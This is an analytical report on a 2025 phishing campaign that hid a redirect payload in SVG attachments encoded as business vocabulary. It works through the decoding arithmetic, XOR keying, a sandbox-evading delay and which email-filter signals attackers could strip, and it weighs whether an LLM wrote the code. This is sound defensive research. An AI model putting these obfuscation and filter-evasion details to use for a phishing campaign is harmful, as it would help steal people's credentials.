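# Microsoft's 2025 report on a phishing campaign that hid its code in business vocabulary, apparently with AI help

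## The campaign and what Microsoft saw of it

In credential phishing, attackers trick people into entering their user names and passwords on a web page that the attackers control. On 18 August 2025 Microsoft Threat Intelligence, the company's team for tracking attackers, detected a small email campaign that appeared to be credential phishing. Microsoft published an analysis of it on 24 September under the title *AI vs. AI*. The emails carried an image file whose name made it look like a PDF. Opening the file ran a script that sent the recipient's browser to a phishing site. The attackers had disguised the working part of that script as a long string of business words such as "revenue", "operations" and "risk".

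Microsoft said that a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can write prose and code on request, had probably helped write the file. It also said that its email filter blocked the campaign using signals that the use of AI had not affected. The two claims are independent, because the filter could have blocked the same file if a person had written all of it, and a failure to block it would not have shown who wrote the code.

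The payload is the part of a malicious file that does the attacker's work, which here was mainly redirecting to the phishing site. Obfuscation means rewriting code so that it still runs but people and scanners cannot easily see what it does. Microsoft said that phishing files commonly use encryption for this, and described the business vocabulary as a new method.

### Why attackers send images

The attachment was an SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) file, a format that web designers use for icons and other drawings. An SVG file contains instructions that the browser follows to draw a picture, written in a plain-text markup language called XML, whereas a JPEG or PNG file stores the picture as pixels. The format also allows scripts in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, so a file that most people take for a picture can run a program when a browser opens it.

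A Windows computer usually opens an SVG attachment in a browser. Double-clicking the file starts the default browser unless the user has set up another program for SVG files, as Brandt explained in *Scalable Vector Graphics files pose a novel phishing threat*, an analysis for the security company Sophos. According to *New SVG-based phishing campaign is a recipe for disaster* (2025), from the rival vendor Malwarebytes, the file instead opens in Microsoft Edge whatever the default browser is, so it would often bypass ad-blockers and web filters installed in other browsers. The script runs in either case. The same Windows behaviour was still helping attackers in June 2026, when Mertens described a new wave of these emails in *New Wave Of Phishing Emails with SVG Files* (2026) for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer-run monitoring service.

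SVG files also appeal to attackers because many mail filters check little more than the file's declared type and do not examine the code inside, according to Cloudflare's *SVGs* (2025). Cloudflare sells a competing filter and so has a reason to stress this gap, but CERT.at (2025), Austria's national computer emergency team, issued much the same warning on 12 June 2025. It advised organisations to treat SVG attachments as generally suspicious and consider blocking them, while cautioning that some businesses use them in ordinary mail. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2025), an entry created that March in a standard public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists the method as "SVG smuggling" and includes redirecting users to malicious websites among its forms.

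On 6 August, twelve days before the campaign, Microsoft (2025) had already told customers that two versions of its Outlook mail program would stop displaying SVG images in the body of a message. SVG attachments would keep working, so the change would not have stopped this attack even if it had come sooner. The delivery method was therefore familiar by August 2025, and the disguise inside the file set the campaign apart.

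### From a stolen mailbox to a human check

The attackers sent their messages from a small business's email account that they had taken over. Microsoft did not name the business or explain how they got in. A genuine account is useful to a phisher because, unlike a newly registered one, it belongs to a real organisation and may have a history of ordinary correspondence.

The attackers then addressed the messages to the same account that sent them and put the real targets in the Bcc field, which hides their addresses from other recipients. Microsoft says attackers do this to get past basic filtering rules and conceal the list of targets.

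The text imitated an automatic notice that someone had shared a file. The attachment's name, "23mb – PDF- 6 pages.svg", suggested a PDF but ended in the file's true extension, .svg. A hurried reader could easily take the size, format and page count for a label that a file-sharing service had produced.

When a browser opened the file, the script turned the business words back into instructions and redirected the browser to a web page. That page asked the visitor to complete a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from automated programs. A CAPTCHA builds trust because people associate security checks with legitimate sites, and it can also keep out the automated scanners that security companies use to inspect suspicious links. It is unclear whether this one was real, because Microsoft labelled its screenshot a Cloudflare verification prompt but elsewhere in the same post listed a "fake CAPTCHA"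 among the attackers' methods. In the campaign that Malwarebytes examined, visitors went on to the next address whatever they did at the prompt.

The hidden code also started browser fingerprinting, which collects details of a visitor's browser and device that together can identify the device, and session tracking, which follows the visitor from one request to the next. Sites can use this information to show different visitors different content, such as a phishing page to an office worker in one country and a blank page to a researcher in another. Microsoft said some phishing operators do this but did not report seeing it in this campaign. One press summary, Help Net Security's *Microsoft spots LLM-obfuscated phishing attack* (2025), described the redirect itself as depending on whether "conditions" were right.

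### The sign-in page that Microsoft did not see

Microsoft wrote that it could see only the first landing page, which had a CAPTCHA, because its systems had detected and blocked the activity. It thought it "very likely" that visitors who passed the test would have reached a fake login page. Microsoft therefore inferred the password theft rather than observing it.

It is a good inference, because other investigators have followed similar attacks through to the end. In the SVG campaigns that Brandt traced in early 2025, nearly all the phishing pages sat behind a Cloudflare CAPTCHA. Visitors who passed it saw Microsoft's real Office 365 login box inside a frame. The attackers' script recorded what they typed, and because the login box was genuine, the attackers could immediately check that the password worked. Brandt's team tested live sites and found that most sent the captured text straight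 to the attackers' server.

On 25 September 2025, the day after Microsoft's post, Malwarebytes described a campaign that used a similar SVG file. Its researcher, Pieter Arntz, decoded the file, followed the redirect through the human check and reached an empty page. He could not work out what conditions would have let him continue. Like Microsoft, he concluded that a fake login form was highly likely, probably one imitating Microsoft 365 or Outlook. His agreement adds little evidence, since he was reasoning from the same general pattern and had not seen the page either.

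SVG attachments do not always lead to a login form. The Austrian campaign in CERT.at's warning used them to download Strela Stealer, a program that steals email credentials from the victim's computer, and Brandt found one SVG file that contained a keystroke logger. But the sequence in Microsoft's case, a redirect followed by a human check on a domain already linked to phishing, is closer to the login-page campaigns than to either of these, so Microsoft's judgment that a fake login page was "very likely" seems about right.

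### How large it was, and who was behind it

Microsoft described the campaign as limited and aimed primarily at organisations in the United States. It did not give the number of messages or targets, so "limited" could mean a few dozen emails or several thousand. It also did not say whether anyone opened the attachment or lost a password. Vendors sometimes publish message and target counts. For a campaign in the summer of 2026, SC Media's *SVG attachments used in widespread phishing campaign* relayed a count of about 26,589 messages to more than 5,500 organisations.

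The technical evidence that Microsoft released is also slight. It consists of two indicators of compromise, which are traces that other defenders can search for in their own records: the attachment's file name and the domain that hosted the phishing content. Microsoft listed 18 August 2025 as the date it first and last saw each one. It also said the domain had been linked to phishing content before the campaign, so the dates probably cover only sightings in this campaign, not the domain's whole history.

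Microsoft saw the campaign on only one day, but the attackers may have continued after that. File names and domains are easy to change, and Microsoft had the best view of mail that passed through its own systems. Malwarebytes analysed a similar file that used recipe words where Microsoft's used business words, and found several versions of it going back to 26 August. *Kratos phishing attack hidden in business term encoding and sophisticated obfuscation*, Rickard's report for the email-security company Sublime Security, describes a much closer match that reached a user of Google's mail service. That file contained an invisible business dashboard and a payload encoded in financial terms.

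Rickard's title connects that second file to Kratos, a phishing kit. A phishing kit is ready-made software, often rented by subscription, that produces phishing messages, attachments and pages. The connection is suggestive, but it does not identify the people behind the August campaign. KnowBe4's *Kratos* (2026) dates the security-training company's first observation of the kit to around the beginning of 2026, more than four months after Microsoft's detection. Microsoft named neither a kit nor an attacker. In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) referred readers to the original post as a detailed example of how the company disrupts AI-assisted phishing, but it added no victim count or attacker's name.

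Coverage of Microsoft's report changed some details. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Flags AI-Driven Phishing* (2025) wrongly gives the detection date as 28 August. Microsoft gave 18 August in the body of its post and beside both indicators. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Generated Code Used in Phishing Campaign Blocked by Microsoft* has the date right but changes Microsoft's "highly likely" on AI authorship to "almost certainly". Malwarebytes wrote that the attackers had "clearly" used AI.

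### Two Microsoft products with separate jobs

The title *AI vs. AI* makes it easy to confuse two products that did different things. Microsoft Defender for Office 365 blocked the campaign. Microsoft describes Defender as a cloud-based email filtering service that protects organisations against phishing and other attacks. It has its own machine-learning models, which analyse where a message comes from, how it behaves and how it reaches its recipients, as well as what the attachment contains.

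Analysts used Security Copilot when they studied the file. It is Microsoft's LLM-based assistant for security staff, built on technology from OpenAI, and one of its advertised uses is analysing suspicious scripts. An analyst types a question in ordinary language. The software adds context from connected security products and threat databases, sends the expanded question to a language model, processes the reply and returns it for the analyst to review.

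The analysts already suspected that the attacker had used AI, because the disguise was so unusual. They gave Security Copilot the contents of the SVG file and asked whether an AI system had generated it. Security Copilot replied that an LLM, or a tool using one, had probably produced the code, which was "not something a human would typically write from scratch". Infosecurity Magazine attributed that quotation to Microsoft, but it came from Security Copilot. Microsoft did adopt the conclusion, though more cautiously, stating that the campaign "likely used AI-generated code".

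Microsoft did not list Security Copilot's answer among the signals behind the block, so an error about who wrote the file would not affect the account of how Defender stopped it. Microsoft sells both products. Its post recommends Defender and suggests ways for customers to use Security Copilot against the same threat, so the company had a commercial interest in both claims.

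## How business words concealed a redirect

The SVG file in Microsoft's case had two disguises. One was an invisible drawing of a business chart, a decoy that the attack could have run without. The other, elsewhere in the file, was a long string of business words that encoded the payload.

Microsoft found a decoy "Business Performance Dashboard" at the top of the file. Its parts, including chart bars and month labels, were all fully transparent. Someone who opened the attachment would have seen a blank page and then the CAPTCHA, so the dashboard can't have been meant for the recipients. It makes sense only for a person or program reading the file as text, where the code for an invisible chart looks much like the code for a visible one. Microsoft gives a similar explanation, that the attackers wanted to mislead anyone who looked at the file casually.

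The attackers put the coded words in an attribute, a named value attached to one element of a drawing. Most attributes set things like colour and position, but designers can also invent their own to hold data for a script. This one was named "data-analytics" and belonged to an invisible piece of text. A browser doesn't display or act on custom attributes like this, so the words did nothing until the script read them.

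### The usual way to hide a redirect

Phishers more often store a payload in Base64, which represents any data with 64 characters (the letters, the digits and two symbols). Cloudflare describes SVG files that carry an entire fake login page in this form. Base64 has no key, so anyone can decode it. Some attackers therefore add a simple cipher called XOR ("exclusive or"), which compares the message with a key bit by bit and writes a 1 where the bits differ and a 0 where they match. Applying the same key again restores the message.

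The files Mertens received in June 2026 used both methods, and their script stored the key in two halves. SecurityWeek's *Threat Actors Use SVG Smuggling for Browser-Native Redirection* describes another campaign found by the security company Ontinue, in which the script decrypted its redirect with a fixed XOR key.

Data treated this way looks like noise. In Base64 the word "https" becomes "aHR0cHM=", and an analyst can easily spot a few thousand characters like that. Software can measure the noise too. *CIC-Trap4Phish* (2026), which presents a dataset for training detectors of phishing attachments, describes 40 features that its software extracts from each HTML file. They include entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the characters are, and counts of suspicious terms such as "eval()", which runs a piece of text as code, and "window.location", which can send the browser to another page.

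A list of business terms could easily get past a scanner that relied on high entropy to find hidden code. A string that uses all 64 Base64 characters equally often has an entropy of 6 bits per character, whereas a string of lower-case letters cannot exceed about 4.7, whatever it encodes.

### Sixty-four words as an alphabet

Microsoft only outlined its file's encoding. It said that pairs or sequences of terms stood for characters or instructions, and that the script processed them in several steps. The details come from the separate, closely matching file that Rickard analyzed. Sublime Security's *Attack spotlight* index dates his analysis to 11 June 2026, almost ten months after the August campaign.

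Rickard's file was a 16-kilobyte SVG named only ".html". It had the same invisible Business Performance Dashboard and "data-analytics" attribute as Microsoft's. Microsoft's post mentions ten of the coded words, counting those in its description of a screenshot, and all ten are on the list Rickard recovered. The two files very probably came from the same template or tool, but Microsoft did not publish its list, and its file may have numbered the words differently.

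The script in Rickard's sample contained 64 business and financial terms, numbered from 0 to 63. "Quarterly" was 0, "annual" was 1, "monthly" was 2, "revenue" was 3, and so on up to "year". Two terms made one character. To decode a pair, the script took the number of the first term and added 64 times the number of the second:

character code = first number + (64 × second number)

The result is a code in ASCII, the standard table that assigns a number to each letter, digit and punctuation mark. Rickard printed the start of the attribute, and the formula decodes that part as follows.

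| Pair of terms | Calculation | Character |
|---|---|---|
| earnings, annual | 40 + 64 = 104 | h |
| risk, annual | 52 + 64 = 116 | t |
| risk, annual | 52 + 64 = 116 | t |
| shares, annual | 48 + 64 = 112 | p |
| yield, annual | 51 + 64 = 115 | s |
| statement, quarterly | 58 + 0 = 58 | : |
| capital, quarterly | 47 + 0 = 47 | / |

Five pairs of business words spell "https", and the next two pairs continue the start of a web address. The first five pairs take up 57 letters, while Base64 encodes "https" in eight characters.

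The scheme is a less efficient version of Base64, with 64 words in place of 64 characters. Each pair of words stands for one byte, a unit of data whose value cannot exceed 255, so the second word can only be one of the first four on the list. Plain English text and web addresses use codes below 128, so the second word in each pair is always "quarterly" or "annual". A careful reader will notice that every other word in the string is one of the same two, which would be unlikely in real business data.

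### From the words to the redirect

The web address at the start of the attribute needed only this step, but the payload went through three more. After turning the word pairs into numbers, the script divided the numbers into blocks of eight and reversed the order within each block. It then subtracted 7 from every number, wrapping around to the top of the range if the result fell below zero. Finally, it combined the numbers with a key using XOR.

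Rickard's extract includes the first four pairs of the payload, enough to follow the whole process by hand. The script reversed each block of eight, so these pairs end up in the eighth, seventh, sixth and fifth places.

| Pair of terms | Number | Place after reversal | Less 7 | Key character | Result of XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| budget, quarterly | 15 | 8 | 8 | d (100) | 108, "l" |
| report, annual | 81 | 7 | 74 | d (100) | 46, a full stop |
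| summary, quarterly | 25 | 6 | 18 | e (101) | 119, "w" |
| investment, annual | 98 | 5 | 91 | 4 (52) | 111, "o" |

In order of position, the four characters are "ow.l", the fifth to eighth characters of "window.location". That is the JavaScript term for the address of the current page.

The script checked that the decoded text began with "window.location.href", the instruction that sends a browser to a new address. It assembled this phrase from character codes, so a search of the file for the phrase would have found nothing. If the text began that way, the script ran it as code and passed it the recipient's email address. The phishing page could then pre-fill the email field, and the attackers could see who had clicked. The script also waited 213 milliseconds before it started. Rickard says that such a delay can get a file past a sandbox, an isolated test environment, that watches only what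 happens immediately.

The key combined a fixed 16-character string, some text decoded from the start of the attribute, and a transaction number. Rickard points out that an analyst therefore cannot take the key from one sample and use it on others. This makes it harder to decode many files automatically, but it does little to protect any single file. The recipient's browser has to decode the payload, so the attachment must contain everything needed to build the key.

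Microsoft's statement that the attackers used business language "instead of" cryptographic obfuscation looks too simple. In Rickard's sample they used both, with the words laid over an XOR cipher of the kind that Mertens and SecurityWeek describe. Microsoft's own file may well have used both too. Microsoft mentions block reversal and "offset correction", which match steps in Rickard's sample, and quotes a code comment about generating a "secure processing token". In Rickard's sample the processing token was the XOR key. But Microsoft does not say what the token did in its file, and its phrase "token-based validation" could mean that the script only checked the token.

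### The recipe version

The recipe-themed file that Malwarebytes decoded had a similar disguise but a much simpler code. It was named "RECElPT.SVG", with a lower-case L in place of the capital I. The script used names such as "menuIngredients", "bakingRound" and "saladBowl", and a hidden attribute held what looked like a list of ingredients.

Odd quantities, such as 141 cups of eggs, revealed that the list was hidden code. To decode it, the script subtracted 100 from the number at the front of each entry and looked up the matching character. The 141 becomes 41, which is a closing bracket. "219cups_flour" gives 119, which is "w", and "205tbsp_eggs" gives 105, which is "i". These are the first two letters of "window", and the full list spelled out a command to replace the current page with one at the attackers' address.

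The script discarded the cups, tablespoons and ingredient names and used only the numbers, so the file would have worked just as well with "219" and "205" alone. The encoding was also weak. The script accepted only printable characters, which have codes from 32 to 126, so every useful quantity had to lie between 132 and 226. An analyst who noticed that range could quickly guess that the script subtracted 100. In the business version, the words themselves encode the payload, so removing them would destroy it. Malwarebytes judged that the file Microsoft described looked even more legitimate at first glance.

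Attackers have since tried other themes. Kaseya's *Fake voicemails, real malware* describes a campaign that ran from June to August 2026 and used a script full of names from biology, such as "intronGap91" and "codonBuf13Go". Kaseya sells the filter that caught the emails. The script spelled out its sensitive strings in plain character codes and fetched the next stage of the attack from a remote server. As with the recipe, the biological names were decoration, although the script did read an encoded value from a hidden attribute.

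### What the vocabulary adds

The business vocabulary adds almost nothing as a code. Rickard notes that telltale terms such as "eval" do not appear in the encoded data, but that is equally true of Base64 and any other substitution. The vocabulary also does not make the payload harder to recover, because the word list is in the file and the first decoding step is simple arithmetic once an analyst has it. Any protection against automatic decoding came mostly from the steps underneath, which would have worked on any set of symbols.

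The business words keep the file's entropy low, don't resemble Base64, and fit the decoy around them. A hidden attribute full of "revenue" and "forecast" seems to belong in a business dashboard, where a block of random characters would stand out. The attackers continued the theme in the script's comments, which mention "business intelligence" and "report configuration". This could plausibly delay a hurried analyst by a few minutes, or get the file past a scanner that searches only for known patterns. An attacker could also swap the 64 terms for 64 others without changing the arithmetic, and a rule written to find the old words would stop working.

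How much this helps in practice is unclear. Rickard writes that the encoded data looks like financial metadata to many email security scanners, but he reports no test of other scanners, and Sublime's own product caught the file. The disguise can also make a file more suspicious, because financial terms packed into an attribute are unusual, and Sublime's software counted them as a warning sign.

The disguise was also limited because the phishing files hid only the payload. Their decoder remained ordinary JavaScript under business-like names, so a scanner that examined the script could still find code that builds text out of numbers and then runs it. *English Shellcode* (2009), by Mason, Small and colleagues, described a fuller disguise more than a decade before attackers had LLMs to help them. Its method turned machine code, both decoder and payload, into text that read as rough English and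 still ran.

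## Whether an LLM wrote the code

Microsoft's case that an LLM probably helped write the file rests on the style of the code, which has traits that are usual in LLM-written code and supposedly rare in code from people or ordinary software. Microsoft's screenshots show these traits, and Rickard's file has most of them too. Anyone who has asked an LLM for a script will also recognise the long names and the comment above every function. But Microsoft gave no evidence that the traits are rare in other code. If a phishing kit written by a person would have them too, finding them is only weak evidence that an LLM was involved.

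### Security Copilot's five indicators

Security Copilot began with the names of functions and variables, such as "processBusinessMetricsf43e08" and "userIdentifierb8db". Each name joins an English description to a random string of hexadecimal digits. According to Microsoft's summary, LLMs often add such suffixes to stop names from clashing and to make code harder to follow. The descriptions do look like LLM code, but the suffixes don't look much like it. Names in one short script seldom clash, and Rickard offers the simpler explanation that random digits defeat filters that search for known function names. A few lines of ordinary code can put new digits in every copy of a file.

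The next indicator was a modular, "over-engineered" structure, with separate blocks for mapping words to characters, reversing the order, correcting the offset and checking a token. Most of this structure follows from the encoding, since each block undoes one step and many programmers would give each step its own block. But the decoder that Rickard printed does contain an unnecessary operation. It divides the first word's number by 64 and keeps the remainder, which changes nothing because that number never exceeds 63. An LLM might well write a line like that, but so might a person who copied it from the matching encoder, where the operation is needed.

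Security Copilot also cited comments in formal business language, such as "Advanced business intelligence data processor". This is probably the best of the five indicators, because LLMs tend to add comments without being asked, while phishers have little reason to document their code. But the comments were also part of the script's disguise as analytics software, so an attacker would want them to sound bland and corporate whether they wrote them by hand or used a model.

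The "formulaic" obfuscation is weak evidence that an LLM wrote the code. Security Copilot flagged the thorough, regular way the file encoded its payload in several stages and created a function while running. Any program that disguises code automatically produces regular output, because it applies the same steps to every input. Programmers were using such tools long before LLMs could write code.

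The last indicator seems partly mistaken. The file opened with an XML declaration, a line that gives the XML version, and wrapped its script in CDATA markers, which make the browser treat everything between them as plain text. Security Copilot described both as unnecessary for the attack and more typical of LLM code meant to be "technically correct". The declaration is optional, though many drawing programs write one by default. The CDATA wrapper probably was necessary. In XML the character "<" opens a new tag, so a script that uses it to mean "less than" breaks the file unless the author wraps the script or writes the character some other way. Rickard's decoder uses "<" in its loops, and the file Microsoft analyzed performed similar steps. Without the wrapper, the browser would very likely have shown an error message instead of the phishing page.

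The comments and descriptive names are therefore some evidence that an LLM wrote the code, and the structure is weaker evidence. The other traits are about as likely in code written without an LLM.

### A template with blanks to fill

Rickard's file provides a way to check whether something other than an LLM could have produced these traits. Neither Microsoft nor Rickard compares the two files, so this comparison is an inference from their separate posts.

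Besides the dashboard title and the "data-analytics" attribute, the files share function and variable names that differ only in the random characters at the end. Microsoft's "processBusinessMetricsf43e08" is "processBusinessMetrics8f1154" in Rickard's file, and "userIdentifierb8db" is "userIdentifier0445". In all the examples that the two posts print with a suffix, the suffix has six characters for functions and four for variables.

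This looks like the work of a program that fills in a template, keeping the chart, the comments and the decoder but inserting new random digits, a new key and a new destination each time. An LLM that wrote the script afresh for each campaign would be very unlikely to choose the same chart title and function names twice, let alone the same suffix lengths. Someone could ask an LLM to change only the digits in an old file, but ordinary software does that faster and without mistakes.

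"AI-generated" could therefore mean that an LLM wrote each file separately, though the comparison makes this unlikely. It could also mean that a developer asked an LLM for the template once, and ordinary software has produced every file since. Or a person could have written the template without any AI. In either of the last two cases, the people who sent the August emails may never have used an LLM themselves.

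Security Copilot's answer that the code likely came from an LLM "or a tool using one" is consistent with some of this. A kit that calls an LLM whenever a customer orders an attachment would fit that description, but a kit whose developer once used a chatbot to write a template fits it less well, because the kit itself uses no LLM. Security Copilot's remark that a human would not typically write such code "from scratch" is weaker than it sounds, since a kit's customers don't write anything from scratch.

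Whether an LLM or a person wrote the template is harder to tell. Rickard took the elaborate scheme as a sign that the attackers had "invested significant effort", and did not suggest that AI had written it. His employer advertises its own AI-powered detection, so it had no obvious reason to avoid mentioning AI. But he did not set out to answer the question, so his silence is weak evidence against AI authorship. I expect an LLM helped with the template, partly because the comments fit but mainly because so many programmers were already using LLMs by 2025.

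### The possible link to Kratos

A phishing kit is the obvious candidate for the program that filled in the template. Rickard's title mentions one, Kratos, but he does not explain the connection. Kratos can produce this kind of file. *The Rise of Kratos* (Jalal, Ravichandhiran and Bodke, 2026), KnowBe4's analysis of the kit, describes a point-and-click generator that makes obfuscated HTML and SVG attachments, QR codes and calendar invitations. The generator personalises them with placeholders such as "++email64++", which fits the way the script in Rickard's file passed on the recipient's address.

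The dates fit less well. *Kratos PhaaS Targets US and EU*, by ANY.RUN, a company that sells a service for running suspicious files safely, reports that the kit's control panel has been active since at least 10 September 2025, 23 days after Microsoft detected the campaign. ANY.RUN's records of Kratos phishing pages begin only in January 2026. The panel could have been active earlier, but nobody has published evidence of an earlier start under the Kratos name.

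In its review of email threats for the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft called the kit "Kratos (formerly Sneaky2FA)". If that is right, the kit existed before it was called Kratos, and the age of the panel matters much less. However, ANY.RUN found that Kratos and Sneaky2FA shared servers but had different code, and it warned that shared hosting does not prove a common operator. Jalal and colleagues say instead that Kratos developed from a family of commercial trojans and password-stealing programs.

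ANY.RUN recognises Kratos mainly by two image files, "barr.svg" and "lg.svg", which the most common version of Kratos's fake login page loads. Microsoft never saw the login page in the August campaign, so its published evidence cannot show whether the page loaded those files. The link to Kratos is plausible but unproven. The argument that the attackers used a template rests on the similarities between the two attachments, so it does not depend on that link.

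### An answer without an error rate

Microsoft's test of its suspicion was also weak. Asking Security Copilot directly whether AI had generated the file invites a yes, and a language model can produce plausible reasons for either answer. Microsoft reported no result for any other file. It could have asked the same question about a hundred phishing attachments, including some from before LLMs could write usable code, and counted how often Security Copilot wrongly attributed them to AI.

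The missing false-alarm rate matters a great deal. Suppose Security Copilot flagged 80% of LLM-written phishing files as synthetic, but also flagged 40% of files from human-written kits. If the two kinds were equally common, a flag would raise the probability that an LLM wrote the file from 50% to only 67%. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, the probability would rise to almost 99%. These percentages are invented for illustration, and Microsoft published no figures from which to calculate the real probability.

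Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on a similar task in *AICD Bench*. They assembled about two million code samples, with machine-written ones from 77 models, and asked two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, whether samples came from a person or a machine. The models scored between 55 and 62 on macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for both classes and has a maximum of 100. Random guessing scored about 46. Both models date from 2025, as does Security Copilot's answer, and newer ones may do better. Security Copilot's added context might also help, but Microsoft did not report that any of it helped show who wrote this file.

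Software trained to detect machine-written code did even worse on unfamiliar material. Orel and colleagues trained detectors on Python, Java and C++ solutions to programming puzzles, then tested them on other languages, including JavaScript, and other kinds of software. None of the trained detectors beat random guessing overall. The detectors' average score was 63 when both the language and the kind of program were familiar, but about 20 when the kind of program was new.

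Every detector misclassified certain human-written samples as AI-written, but no AI-written sample was misclassified by all of them. Orel and colleagues found no consistent LLM-like traits in the misclassified human samples. They concluded that the detectors had flagged this code because it fell outside the usual range of human code in the detectors' training data. A phishing script that hides a web address in financial terms is also well outside that range. However, Microsoft's file did have recognisable LLM-like traits, so the code's strangeness was not the only reason to suspect AI use.

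Even this benchmark contains little that resembles the August attachment. It excludes automatically generated files, overly complex code and samples with lines longer than 400 characters. An SVG file from a phishing kit, with its payload in one long attribute, would probably have been excluded for more than one of those reasons.

*From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger detector for ordinary software. It compares how probable each piece of a file is under two copies of a small language model, one tuned on machine-written code and the other on human-written code. Xu and colleagues tested it on 11,773 files written wholly or partly by AI and 2,541 written by humans. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the human files, the best version caught 48.4% of the AI files. It also wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022.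 A positive result would be some evidence that AI helped write a file, at least for the kinds of code tested.

When Xu and colleagues removed comments from the code, the catch rate of one version of their detector fell from 47.1% to 21.4%, so much of the useful signal was in the comments. In the August attachment, the comments also served as camouflage, which makes them a less reliable clue to authorship. Xu and colleagues also ran their detector on the *AICD Bench* samples without retraining it, and even the best version caught only about 16% of the machine-written code at the same 1% setting.

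Detectors can also miss disguised AI code. *Droid* (2025), the project on which Orel and colleagues built their benchmark, found most existing detectors almost useless against models that its researchers had trained to write like people. This does not make Microsoft's file any less likely to be AI-written, but it means that investigators who look for verbose, tidy code will find only the AI-written attacks whose creators did not hide the style.

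### Cases with other kinds of evidence

A year later, Microsoft still looked to style for signs of AI, but more cautiously. *Protecting organizations from AI-assisted executive impersonation and invoice fraud* (Microsoft, 2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails between 3 and 5 August 2026. They impersonated chief executives and asked accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000 for a fake invoice from the software company ServiceNow. Microsoft pointed to long comments in the emails' HTML code, labelled sections, a highly uniform template, em dashes and banners made of equals signs. It added that these signs "do not independently establish the extent" to which AI had generated the content.

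The comments are somewhat better evidence of LLM use in the invoice case. They described the layout of the email, and recipients would not normally see them, so they had no obvious role in the deception. But human designers also label the sections of email templates, and any template produces uniform messages. Microsoft's caveat would apply equally to its 2025 post.

Investigators had much more evidence about EvilTokens, a phishing service that criminals rented through the messaging app Telegram. Microsoft and its partners seized 50 of the service's websites under a US court order in September 2026. Microsoft linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*). Customers used a chatbot to search stolen mail. It had preset prompts for finding discussions of wire transfers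 and the people who controlled payments, according to Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*.

Outside researchers had identified one of the models as Llama, Meta's family of language models, months before the seizure. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, reports that the security company Sekoia found the service's fraud tools using Llama on servers run by the company Groq. Devendorf (2026), in *EvilTokens*, an analysis for the email-security vendor Abnormal, also found that the service's mail program summarised messages with Llama. These findings are direct evidence that the attacks used AI, and they do not depend on judging coding style.

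The evidence that AI wrote EvilTokens itself is harder to check. Greig reports that investigators found the platform "largely" vibe coded, meaning its developers built it mostly by describing what they wanted to a language model. Kapko reports a narrower claim from Microsoft, that the creators developed "portions" of it with AI. Neither explains how the investigators knew. The investigators may have had good evidence, since Microsoft identified two alleged operators and London police seized the men's devices. But Microsoft's court filings were still sealed when Kapko wrote.

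EvilTokens is also an example of what "a tool using one" can mean. *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind ‘EvilTokens’* (Roberts, 2026) reports that a Coinbase investigator who worked on the case said its features let anyone vibe code a customised attack. Such a service could produce a new file each time, whereas the two business-themed attachments had matching function names.

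Logs of attackers' prompts to an AI system would be stronger evidence of authorship than any of these stylistic signs, because an investigator could match a request to the code that came back. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed prompt logs that Talos had collected from attackers' machines, which ran tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Microsoft has published no such logs for the August 2025 file.

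## Why the filter caught it, and how far that result extends

Whether or not AI wrote the file, Defender for Office 365 blocked the emails that carried it. Microsoft listed five signals the filter used: emails addressed to their own sender with the recipients in Bcc, an SVG file named like a PDF, a redirect to a known phishing domain, obfuscated code, and session tracking and browser fingerprinting, which automated analysis found on the site. The obfuscation counted against the file even though the method was new.

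Apart from the known phishing domain, each of these signals also has innocent uses. Clubs email themselves and put their members in Bcc, companies obfuscate scripts to stop competitors copying them, and banks fingerprint browsers to catch fraud. Few legitimate messages combine them all. Microsoft did not publish the weight of each signal, so outsiders can't tell whether Defender would have blocked the emails without the known domain.

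### What AI leaves unchanged

Microsoft argues that most of the evidence Defender uses comes from outside the payload. An attacker who uses an LLM to write the payload still needs a mailbox to send from, a pretext and a site to collect passwords, so AI-written obfuscation does not defeat the filter by itself.

That conclusion is modest and probably right. But Microsoft also makes a stronger claim, that the use of AI affected none of the signals in this case. One of those signals was the obfuscation, which Microsoft thought AI had helped to write. A better disguise might have hidden that the file contained obfuscated code at all.

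Two other signals, the redirect's domain and the site's behaviour, depended on the payload indirectly. The redirect was inside the encoded part of the file, so Defender had to decode that part or run the file before it could check either. Microsoft does not say which Defender did. Running the file is more likely, because the script then decodes itself and a new encoding makes no difference. But attackers can write code that does nothing harmful in a test environment, and the 213-millisecond delay in Rickard's file was a crude attempt at this. If such a trick had worked, Defender would have had neither signal.

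### What an attacker could change

A fresh domain would have removed the strongest signal, and phishing services routinely replace their domains. According to Microsoft, the operators of Tycoon2FA, a widely used phishing kit, began moving to addresses ending in .digital, .business and .company in January 2026, and by late March more than 41% of their domains ended in .ru. A new domain can also look suspicious, and Defender considers a domain's characteristics, but attackers can avoid that problem by taking over an old domain. Rickard thought the sender of his sample had done so, because the sending domain dated from 2019.

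Attackers can remove the Bcc signal just as easily, since a short script can send each target a separate message. On 1 June 2026 a fraudster used a Python script and Amazon's bulk-email service to reach more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in less than three hours. Microsoft found that the script varied the details in each message and that the emails passed the standard checks on the sending domain. They had no link or attachment because the fraudster wanted replies, so none of the five signals from August 2025 would have applied. Microsoft did not attribute this campaign to AI.

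The signals the filter used may not depend on whether a person or an LLM wrote the payload, but an attacker who also uses AI for the message and its delivery can change several of them. An LLM can write a convincing email or a sending script as easily as a payload, and Microsoft's 2025 post acknowledges that attackers are experimenting with AI to make lures more persuasive.

### Whether AI code gives itself away

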